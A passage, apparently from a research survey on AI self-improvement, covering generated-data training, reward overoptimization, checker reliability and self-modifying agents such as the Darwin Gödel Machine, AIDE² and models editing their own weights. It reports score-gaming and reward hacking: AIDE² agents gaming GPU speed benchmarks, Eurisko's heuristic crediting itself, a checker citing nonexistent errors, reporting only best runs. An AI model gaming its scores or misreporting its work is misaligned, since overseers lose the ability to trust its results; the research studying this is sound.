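The bell curve shows why. Suppose every generation fits its curve to all the data so far and then adds 100 new samples. By generation i, the newest samples are only 1/i of the total. Working through the same calculation for the combined data, the expected variance in generation i falls by a factor of

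1 − 1/(n × i²).

The losses shrink fast enough that their total is finite. With n = 100, more than 98% of the variance remains after any number of generations, compared with 37% after 100 generations when each generation discards the old data.

However, a curve fitted only to the original 100 numbers would have 99% of the variance. Adding generated data to the original prevents most of the damage in this example, but it doesn't improve on the original data. To get a stronger model, someone or something still has to select or correct the generated material. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes later analyses in which the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. The evidence therefore supports warning against replacing real data with unselected output, but it doesn't show that generated data makes models worse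 in general.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Even when filtering works, the successor may only become more reliable at what the original model could already do occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many tries at each problem. If training had added new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model fails on every try.

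The opposite pattern appeared in mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained successor when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the one-try success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 tries fell.

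Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of tries and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero, perhaps because B needs an approach that rarely earned a reward. The average success rate with one try rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 tries, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A.

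The researchers read the base models' written solutions to some of the hardest problems to check whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. In a set of school mathematics problems, there were 25 that the base model solved only rarely, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained valid reasoning. The researchers also found that the base model was quite likely to write the solutions that the trained model produced. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of tries.

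Other studies support part of this account. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in smaller models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got right only after training. With 64 tries, the base model solved all 29. It also found that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers correctly, though longer training modestly improved its reasoning. Some of the large early gains in this field may therefore come from formatting.

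The main opposing evidence comes from longer training. *ProRL* (2025) reports that its trained model solved some kinds of problem that the base model could not solve in any number of tries. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the method as long training with periodic resets and says it led to strategies absent from the base model. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result, so the two findings don't directly conflict.

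Findings on whether a model's own output can train a stronger model depend partly on how rare an ability can be before it counts as absent. A solution with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on each try has only a 23% chance of appearing in 256 tries. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that such training makes no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But training on easier problems can help the model solve harder ones that share the same steps.

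Reliability and ability are hard to separate in practice. If a base model answers correctly once in 256 tries, that answer is useful only to someone who can recognize it as correct. Greater reliability at each step also lets a model finish long tasks that it would otherwise almost never complete.

Current evidence suggests that short training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, and sometimes makes its outputs less varied. Longer training can extend what a model does, but researchers have not yet measured well by how much. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion weights, so their results may not hold for the much larger models that companies now train. They also found that models could improve a lot within the base models' existing range. With all six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's score with one try was more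 than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 tries.

### How laboratories use generated data

Company reports describe training extensively on generated data, nearly always after selecting which data to use. In its 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta says that code written by a larger model helped its smaller models, but that training the largest model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. The largest model could learn from its own output when Meta ran the generated programs and tests and gave the model the errors to correct.

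DeepSeek combined several of the methods. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved problems well, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so the company began training its main model, R1, on a few thousand selected examples of clear reasoning. After a stage of reinforcement learning, it had the model generate solutions, kept hundreds of thousands that were correct and readable, and used them to train the next version and smaller models. One of the smaller ones, the distilled model in Yue and colleagues' comparison, solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries.

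Distillation gives a smaller model abilities that the larger model already had, so it can make a capable model cheaper without improving the best one. To improve the best model, a laboratory needs new problems whose solutions it can check reliably, more capable base models, or both.

### What each method needs from outside

| Method | What the model's own output does not supply | What stops the gains |
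|---|---|---|
| Averaging out errors | Varied sources whose mistakes differ | Mistakes that most sources share |
| Filtering by a checker | Correct answers, or a program that tests them | Problems the model never solves, and faulty reasoning that passes |
| A stronger learner | A student that already knows more than its teacher | The student's own knowledge, and teacher errors it learns to copy |
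| Self-set problems with a program as checker | The rules of the programming language and the computing to run programs | Skills that the exercises do not practice |
| Self-set problems with a vote as checker | A way to reject invalid questions and wrong majorities | Labels that get less accurate from round to round |

The outside contribution can be small compared with the amount of generated data. Python, for example, is a fixed program that can check any number of new exercises. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses a small amount of human supervision to keep the model's self-generated questions from drifting and becoming repetitive. How often a loop needs outside help depends on how quickly its own checker becomes unreliable. R-Zero went three rounds without help before its solver got worse. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go to score millions of games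 correctly.

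## What happens when the score being optimized is imperfect

Few improvement loops have a checker as reliable as the rules of Go. Most rely on test suites, benchmarks or judging models, which measure quality with some error. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will favor those whose scores overstate their quality.

### Picking the best of 100 candidates

Suppose a designer proposes 100 candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The checker's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5.

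Part of that score is luck. If X is the true quality and Z the error, a candidate with a score of s has an expected quality of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner is worth only about 1.8. With an error three times as large, the fraction falls to one tenth:

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
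| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

When a system selects the candidate with the highest score, more noise in the scoring raises the winner's score on average but lowers its actual quality. An agent that reruns one experiment many times and reports only the best run gets a higher score in the same way, without improving anything.

Trying more candidates improves the winner only slowly. When the error is 3, the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates scores about 12.2 but is worth about 1.2. Better measurement helps more, and averaging nine independent scores reduces the error from 3 to 1. Scoring 100 candidates nine times each yields a winner worth 1.8, while scoring 900 candidates once yields one worth about 1.0.

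### A score that rewards the wrong thing

Averaging works because random errors cancel. Suppose instead that the error of 3 comes from a judging model that scores long answers too highly, and that length is unrelated to quality. The winner still scores 7.9 and is worth 0.8, but scoring each answer nine times with the same judge no longer helps, because the judge makes the same error on a given answer every time.

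The damage is greater when too much of the rewarded feature lowers quality. Suppose answers improve up to 300 words and get worse after that, but the judge learned only from examples shorter than 300 words, so it learned that longer is better. A mild search might settle on 250-word answers, while a more thorough one finds 2,000-word answers that score higher but are worse.

Bell-curve noise alone cannot produce such a decline, because the formula above always gives a higher expected quality for a higher score. If true quality falls as the score rises, something else is wrong with the score.

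### How true quality rises and then falls

AI researchers had often seen results get worse when a system optimized an imperfect score too far, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the decline carefully. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected the answers that a reward model scored highest and scored them again with the reference model.

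They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the selected answers differ statistically from the model's usual ones. For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The winner's average gain in reference score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly it then falls. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best of about 150 answers gives the largest gain, and picking the best of 24 million is no better than picking at random.

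The researchers chose the formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it on selections from up to 60,000. Larger checkers and more training data both led to higher true quality. A larger answering model did not make the decline start noticeably sooner. Because a model stood in for people, the experiment leaves out errors that arise when the answers people choose differ from what they actually want.

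Later work measured how much the checker's training data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model, M comparisons support a true gain of at most

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. This grows extremely slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by less than 40%.

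Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range of M with a reference judge of 70 billion weights, picking from up to 8,192 answers. The best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely, even when random errors reversed a third of the comparisons. However, a plain logarithm fitted some of the data equally well. They also cite findings that quality rises and falls in the same way when developers train a model directly on preferences, and that combining several checkers reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

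### A training loop that changed course

A loop can detect such a decline if it has a second, independent score. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that ran four rounds of further training on a language model with 30 billion weights, over several weeks and without human intervention. The goal was to do well in a public NVIDIA contest on logical puzzles.

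In every round, eight coding agents started from the same code, which people had prepared and checked. One reran it unchanged to measure random variation, and the others tried changes to the data or the training method. Another agent read the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round. The trained models did not carry over between rounds.

| Round | Internal score | Public leaderboard score |
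|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The jump in the internal score in round 3 came largely from equation puzzles, the model's most obvious weakness, where the score rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. The leaderboard score barely moved. When the system gave these puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The instructions for round 4 were therefore to find changes that might raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

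The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked 8th of about 4,000 on June 1, 2026. Shi and colleagues present the change of course as the system's discovery, but people had prepared for it with fixed rules that made the leaderboard authoritative and required the system to track the gap between the two scores. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the system's greatest success. The system itself found which puzzles caused the gap and what to try instead.

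The system consulted the leaderboard in each round, so the leaderboard was not a fully held-out test either. The gain over the last two rounds was only 0.02. The evidence comes from one campaign on one benchmark, and nobody has repeated it.

### From proof checkers to a model's opinion of itself

Chen and colleagues rank checkers by how far a loop can rely on them:

| Checker | Main weakness |
|---|---|
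| Proof checkers and type systems | They apply only to claims in a formal language |
| Running the program, including tests and benchmarks | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judges, including language models | They are limited by their own competence, and the loop can exploit their errors |
| A model's own confidence or consistency | Confident mistakes score well |

The link between reliable checkers and larger gains has been described as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. Comparing projects cannot establish that reliable checkers cause the larger gains, because tasks with strong checkers, such as coding, may also be easier to learn for other reasons. A better test would change only the checker in a given loop.

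In several experiments, more accurate scores led to better results. The architecture search method ENAS did far better against random designs once it learned from accurate scores. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained on a judging model's verdicts eventually collapsed, even as its reward kept rising. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

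Training on majority votes can fail in the same way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy collapsed just as the self-assigned reward jumped. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an experiment in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. The paper explains that a habit affecting every answer, such as favoring a particular value, earns reward on all the problems at once, while learning specific to one problem earns reward only on that problem.

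The effect of an imperfect checker also depends on what the model has already learned. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, deliberately corrupted the answers used for training. Qwen models, which had already seen a great deal of mathematics, still improved at it. Llama models did worse at mathematics once half the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles, which were less familiar to it. After more training on mathematics and on examples of explicit reasoning, a small Llama model could also learn from corrupted answers.

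Wrong votes may also do less harm than their number suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why training on majority votes can resemble training on verified answers, and whether the errors in a batch share a component. Errors without a shared component should largely cancel, as random measurement errors do. According to the paper, it is not yet settled when such training works.

Even a perfect checker does not guarantee steady improvement. The rules of Go scored all of KataGo's games correctly, but self-play did not uncover the ring attack. The ordering is therefore a better guide to how reliable a loop's score is than to how much the system will improve.

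### Improving the checker along with the system

If a fixed checker becomes unreliable as the system changes, it can be retrained repeatedly. Gao and colleagues calculated the possible benefit. In their reinforcement learning experiments, true quality followed d(α − β ln d), where d measures how far the system has moved from its starting point. If α and β stay the same, retraining the checker k times at equal intervals of d adds βd ln k to true quality. This reduces the decline from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from random error, which they associate with α.

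The system in Wu and Raghunathan's *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) writes an answer, uses a checker to criticize it, and revises it for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained checker, the scores rose while accuracy stagnated. The checker found errors more reliably when it could see a reference solution, so the researchers trained it to give the same criticism without one. On science questions that the original model had almost never solved, accuracy reached 21.0% with the trained checker, compared with 2.1% with the untrained one.

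The researchers also trained the answering model using its own criticism, without reference solutions. Its accuracy on hard mathematics after 20 rounds of revision rose from 30.4% to 39.4%, compared with 43.3% when the trained checker supplied the criticism. But the loop still used outside information, because the reward depended on known final answers.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets checkers evolve alongside agents that rewrite their own code. Each checker stays fixed for a stage of the search, and a new one replaces it only if it does better on a fixed set of human or test verdicts. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old checker. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, adding an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests produced an agent that passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent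 from a search with fixed evaluation.

The results were less clear for mathematical proofs, which had no automatic test. The best evolved system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system, but it earned full marks less often. When Iacob and colleagues removed their own evolved grader from the judging panel, the evolved system lost its lead, averaging 4.03 to the human-designed system's 4.08.

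A paper reviewer produced by the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted made the two acceptance rates similar but reduced accuracy. No human reviewers read the AI-written papers, so nobody knows how many deserved rejection.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest case for improving a model and its checker together. Mathematicians graded an initial set of proofs, and a checker learned to predict their grades. The checker could earn full reward by giving the right grade but citing an error that didn't exist, so the researchers trained a second checker to test whether the reported errors were real. A proof writer then learned from the first checker's grades, and its new proofs were used to train a better checker.

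At first, people graded the new proofs. In the last two iterations, the checkers graded them instead, analyzing each proof many times and voting on whether the reported errors were real. The final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded those proofs, so the result does not depend on the system's own checkers. A learned judge can therefore support large gains, even though it ranks low in the ordering.

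Repeated checking works well when errors are independent. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 independent analyses all miss it is less than one in a million. But more analyses will not help if the checker cannot recognize that kind of flaw.

A checker that shares its weights with the system it judges is especially likely to share its blind spots. Shao and colleagues found that, without special training, their proof writer tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a related problem, in which Claude Sonnet 4, a relatively weak checker, could not identify errors in solutions by stronger models. Developers have since replaced these models.

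A checker has to improve as the system improves, or the loop will begin to reward errors the checker misses. In DeepSeek's checks, the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgment, but two iterations are too few to tell whether the grades would stay accurate over a longer run.

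## Whether an improved system is also a better improver

DeepSeek's proof writer and proof checker improved together, but the human-written procedure that trained them did not change. Since the 1970s, researchers have also tried to build programs that improve their own methods of improvement.

### Eurisko

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, a program that explored a subject using heuristics, rules of thumb such as looking at extreme cases of a promising idea. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as the ideas it studied, so it could apply one heuristic to another. For example, it could narrow a rule that failed too often or generalize one that worked.

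In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a game of space battles. The fleet won, and a new design won in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat had regularly gone through the program's results and discarded the dead ends, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

Eurisko gave every heuristic a score for its worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One heuristic that Eurisko created reached nearly the highest possible score by finding valuable discoveries and adding its own name to their lists of contributors.

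Eurisko's progress also depended on how Lenat represented ideas. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown wrote that AM, an earlier program that explored mathematics, represented its ideas as short LISP programs, and that a small change to one often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics needed much longer programs, and small changes usually broke them. Lenat therefore designed a new language in which heuristics were short. But Eurisko eventually stopped finding useful heuristics, and Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to write down by hand the common-sense knowledge he thought such programs lacked.

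### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only once it has proved that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for a better rewrite. It searches for these proofs while it works, using a formal description of its own code, hardware, surroundings and goal. The rewrite can replace any part of the machine, including the proof search.

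It is rarely possible in practice to prove that a change will improve a system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help, or it may confuse the agent's language model, depending on the model's training. Practical systems therefore test each change and keep the ones that score well, so they sometimes keep a change that scored well only by luck.

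### Measuring recursive gain

Sunehag gives the criterion for a better successor an exact form, called recursive gain. Let wₜ(q, λ) be the least work that system t needs to produce a successor better than itself by an amount q, with at most λ bits of outside information. A round shows recursive gain if

wₜ₊₁(q, λ) < wₜ(q, λ),

or if the successor can achieve a larger q than its designer could with the same work and information. The designer must also have contributed, meaning that a change to some part of it would have changed the successor.

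Language models give different results on each run, so Sunehag compares the work needed for the same chance of success. Suppose 2% of a designer's proposals achieve the required gain. It then needs 114 proposals for a 90% chance of at least one success. If 3% of its successor's proposals would succeed from the same starting system, the successor would need only 76 and would pass a swap test. But the successor has to improve on itself, which may be harder. If only 1.5% of its proposals succeed at that, it needs 153, more than the original designer needed, so there is no recursive gain. In the d/g condition, a swap test measures only g, but recursive gain requires g to be greater than d.

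Recursive gain doesn't require intelligence. One of Sunehag's examples is a program that partly sorts an unsorted catalogue as it looks up words. It keeps the groups it has made, so later searches have less to go through. Undoing the first division made in one round makes the next round take as much work as the last. The gains end when the catalogue is sorted.

### Learned optimizers and STOP

An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. People usually write this rule, but a small neural network can learn to do the same job. In 2021 Luke Metz and colleagues used a group of such networks, starting from random weights, to train themselves. A fixed procedure repeatedly replaced the weaker networks with copies of the stronger ones.

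Progress was slow at first and then sped up, because a better optimizer is also better at training optimizers. Each round changed the rule that the next round followed, whereas a compiler soon reaches its fixed point because its source stays the same. People still chose the form of the networks, the training tasks and the replacement procedure.

STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, does something similar with program code. It starts with a short program called an improver, which asks a language model for better versions of another program and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for other tasks, which is a direct measure of its ability as an improver.

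STOP's improver got better over several rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but got worse on average with the weaker GPT-3.5. The starting code and the procedure were the same, so the difference came from the language model, which STOP could not change.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies self-modification to a whole coding agent. It keeps an archive that starts with one simple agent. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent receives a suggestion based on its failures and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

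Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
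| Only the best agent so far has offspring | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows the results without self-modification, where the original agent writes every change. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so almost two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain did not require improved editors. The other 11 points suggest that improved agents were also better at making changes. Another sign is that 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit.

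The comparison is not a true swap test because the two versions were soon editing different agents. The researchers report variation between runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The improvements also helped with a different language model. The system had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The changes included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts before choosing one.

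### A good agent can have poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that this does not reliably hold, so their Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later version of the same idea, evaluates an agent by the combined results of its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its descendants average 35%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 48%. A search guided only by an agent's own score would keep modifying A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B because B's descendants score higher.

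Descendants' scores are not a clean measure of a designer either, because they also depend on how easy the starting agent is to improve.

### A swap test with a clear result

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to improve agents separately from the ability to do tasks. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that suggests what to change, and the agents could not modify it. A hyperagent has one part that does tasks and another that proposes changes, and the second part can rewrite both.

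The researchers first evolved hyperagents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the evolved parts to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The improving part stayed fixed while it produced 50 new agents. These are the median gains in grading accuracy over five runs:

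| Part that does tasks | Part that proposes changes | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.10 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

The first and third rows compare different designers given the same starting agent and the same number of attempts. The evolved designer did far better, on a task that had not been used to produce it. Its code had gained a record of which changes had worked and a memory for plans and explanations. When the researchers repeated the comparison with agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that they had adapted by hand to the first two tasks, the median gain was zero.

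The original designer was deliberately simple, which made it easy to beat. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format.

There is much less evidence that the gains compound. In a longer test, the part of the system that makes improvements could keep changing while the system produced 200 agents. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached an accuracy of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began with the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved hyperagents had a large advantage in a short search, but most of it had disappeared by the end of a long one. The language models and the rules for testing agents and choosing which to modify stayed the same throughout.

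### How AIDE² rewrites a research agent

AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues built at the company Weco AI, improves agents that do AI research. It consists of two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains. The agent edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both its language model and running the code. It then submits one solution.

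In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. The new version works through the same tasks, which cover machine learning, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and the harnesses of other agents. Its grade is the average score of its submissions on data it never sees. It replaces the best version only if its grade is higher.

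The hidden grading affected which rewrites were rejected. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version on the visible score. Because the budget is fixed, a rewrite cannot win simply by using more resources.

The main run began with a stripped-down research agent and produced 99 rewrites over eight days. AIDE² accepted seven of them, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

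The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, and its prompts contained the full history of its attempts. The final agent alternated between five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly continued its best solution under a different one. It also replaced the full history with a short summary, which made its prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget can pay for more attempts.

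### Tests outside the loop

The average accepted rewrite raised the grade by about 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so some of the seven may have been lucky. They therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Agent | Programming contests (rating) | Machine-learning contests (percentile) | Research code (improvement) | Weather model (gain in forecast skill) |
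|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 67.8 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Agent from step 47 | 1,713 | 73.0 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Final agent, from step 85 | 1,790 | 72.2 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 70.8 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

The overall gain is clearly real. The weather task is the strongest evidence that it is general, because the selection tasks included nothing like it. But the last two accepted rewrites helped mainly on the programming contests, and results on two benchmarks fell slightly.

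Srikanth and colleagues also measured score-gaming on a separate task, writing fast routines for graphics processors. The agents saw only how fast each routine ran by itself. The researchers then used the routines in real training programs and counted a case as gaming if less than half of the speedup remained or the routine crashed. Out of only 38 cases, the starting agent gamed 21 (55%) and the final agent gamed 12 (32%). The rate for the human-built agent was 39%. AIDE² did not directly select against gaming, though its hidden grading favored solutions that also worked on unseen data.

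In one task, the grading script marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The final agent's code fixes this fault. The fix is useful, but it means that part of a rise in the grade can come from repairing the test.

### Who should drive the loop

In the main run, the human-built agent rewrote the research agents every time, and none of the improved agents served as designer. The rising grade therefore shows that a fixed designer can produce a series of better research agents, but not that any of those agents was a better designer.

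Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in an experiment they call the ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Both began by rewriting the step-47 agent, and each completed three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one.

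The difference of 0.002 is well within the noise. If final grades varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.005, comparing three runs of each kind could reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.011. Detecting a true difference of 0.002 would take around 100 runs of each kind, and each run would last about four days at the pace of the main run.

The final grades may also be a poor way to compare the two designers. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the human-built agent took about 40. If both were approaching a limit set by the tasks and the language model, a faster designer would still have finished at about the same grade. Under Sunehag's measure, reaching that grade in half the steps would count as better. But with three runs each, the difference in speed may also be due to chance, and the researchers do not claim it as a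 result.

The test also leaves out the starting agent, so it doesn't show whether the step-47 agent is a better designer than the agent it came from. It may be much better and still only match an agent that engineers spent two years on.

The underlying language models never changed. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash powered the research agents. AIDE² can change how an agent uses its model, but not the model's knowledge or reasoning ability. That still leaves considerable room for improvement. With a budget of $20 per run, the final agent with Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on the programming contests, while the starting agent with Claude Fable 5, a far more expensive model, scored 1,796.

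### The cost of testing candidates

Testing a new agent usually costs much more than proposing it, which helps explain why swap tests are rare. *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview of recursive self-improvement from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), cites an estimate that testing accounts for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. A designer that needs half as many candidates would save almost half the total, even if each proposal took somewhat longer.

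ELITE, a system from November 2026, avoids most of this testing. It writes several changes to the same agent, compares their code and merges the parts that fit together, without using task scores to choose among them. According to 虎嗅网, ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE. These scores measure the agents produced, so they do not show whether an agent that ELITE has improved would be a better designer.

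### A model that edits its own weights

AIDE² rewrites only harnesses, but in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its own weights directly. They used Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, and blocked every form of training.

In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write code to read and change its weights, and it could run itself up to 20 times on batches of problems or texts to see what an edit did. Before the model could submit an edit, the researchers' software tested the edit on reserved problems. The model saw the result, then chose whether to submit the edit or withdraw it.

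The original model often failed because it kept repeating itself until it ran out of space. In the most successful session, the model made the same small change to all 48 of its linear-attention layers. It explained that this would make the layers' running summaries fade faster, so its reasoning would get stuck less often. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the share of answers that ran out of space fell 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from finishing more answers rather than from learning new mathematics.

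The model withdrew in five of the eight sessions. In three of these, it had found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two it gave up its edit after the final test. The three submitted edits gave these results:

| Session | Accuracy on new problems | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | 61.3% | +4.0 points |
| 8 | 63.8% | +6.6 points |

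Smaller models in the same family failed at an earlier version of the task, which had no final test. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model solved no problems in any test of its edits and eventually withdrew them. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These models mostly tried random changes, while the largest model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers. This suggests that the ability depends on size, though each smaller model worked on its own weights in only one session.

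The largest model could also partly repair a copy of itself in which the researchers had replaced eight rows of weights with noise. The copy's math accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The undamaged model planned the repair, so the damaged copy did not fix itself.

### Why eight sessions are not a recursive sequence

Fan and colleagues describe the model as getting better over eight consecutive sessions, but every session began with the original weights, so the model that made the edit in session 8 was no more capable than the one that made the first edit. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one rather than building on it.

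The rising accuracy therefore depends on the order of the sessions. If the same three edits had come in reverse order, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3% to 57.8%. Three different results will be in rising order by chance one time in six. The eight sessions are repeated attempts by one designer, so they are evidence of improvement but not of recursive gain. A recursive sequence would require the edited model to run the next session on its own new weights, which the researchers leave to future work.

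In *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), by Fan, Wang and colleagues, a frontier language model edited the weights of a much smaller one over four rounds. Only the second round produced an edit that also worked on held-out problems. The fourth round started from the model with that edit but produced no further edit worth keeping. The frontier model never changed, so a successful fourth round would have shown that the smaller model had room to improve, not that the frontier model had become better at editing.

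## What AI contributes to building new models at AI companies

AI companies train their next model with code, data and methods that the current model helped to produce, so the current model's work can improve its successor. When a frontier model edits a much smaller one, any improvement is limited to the smaller model.

### A faster routine in Gemini's training

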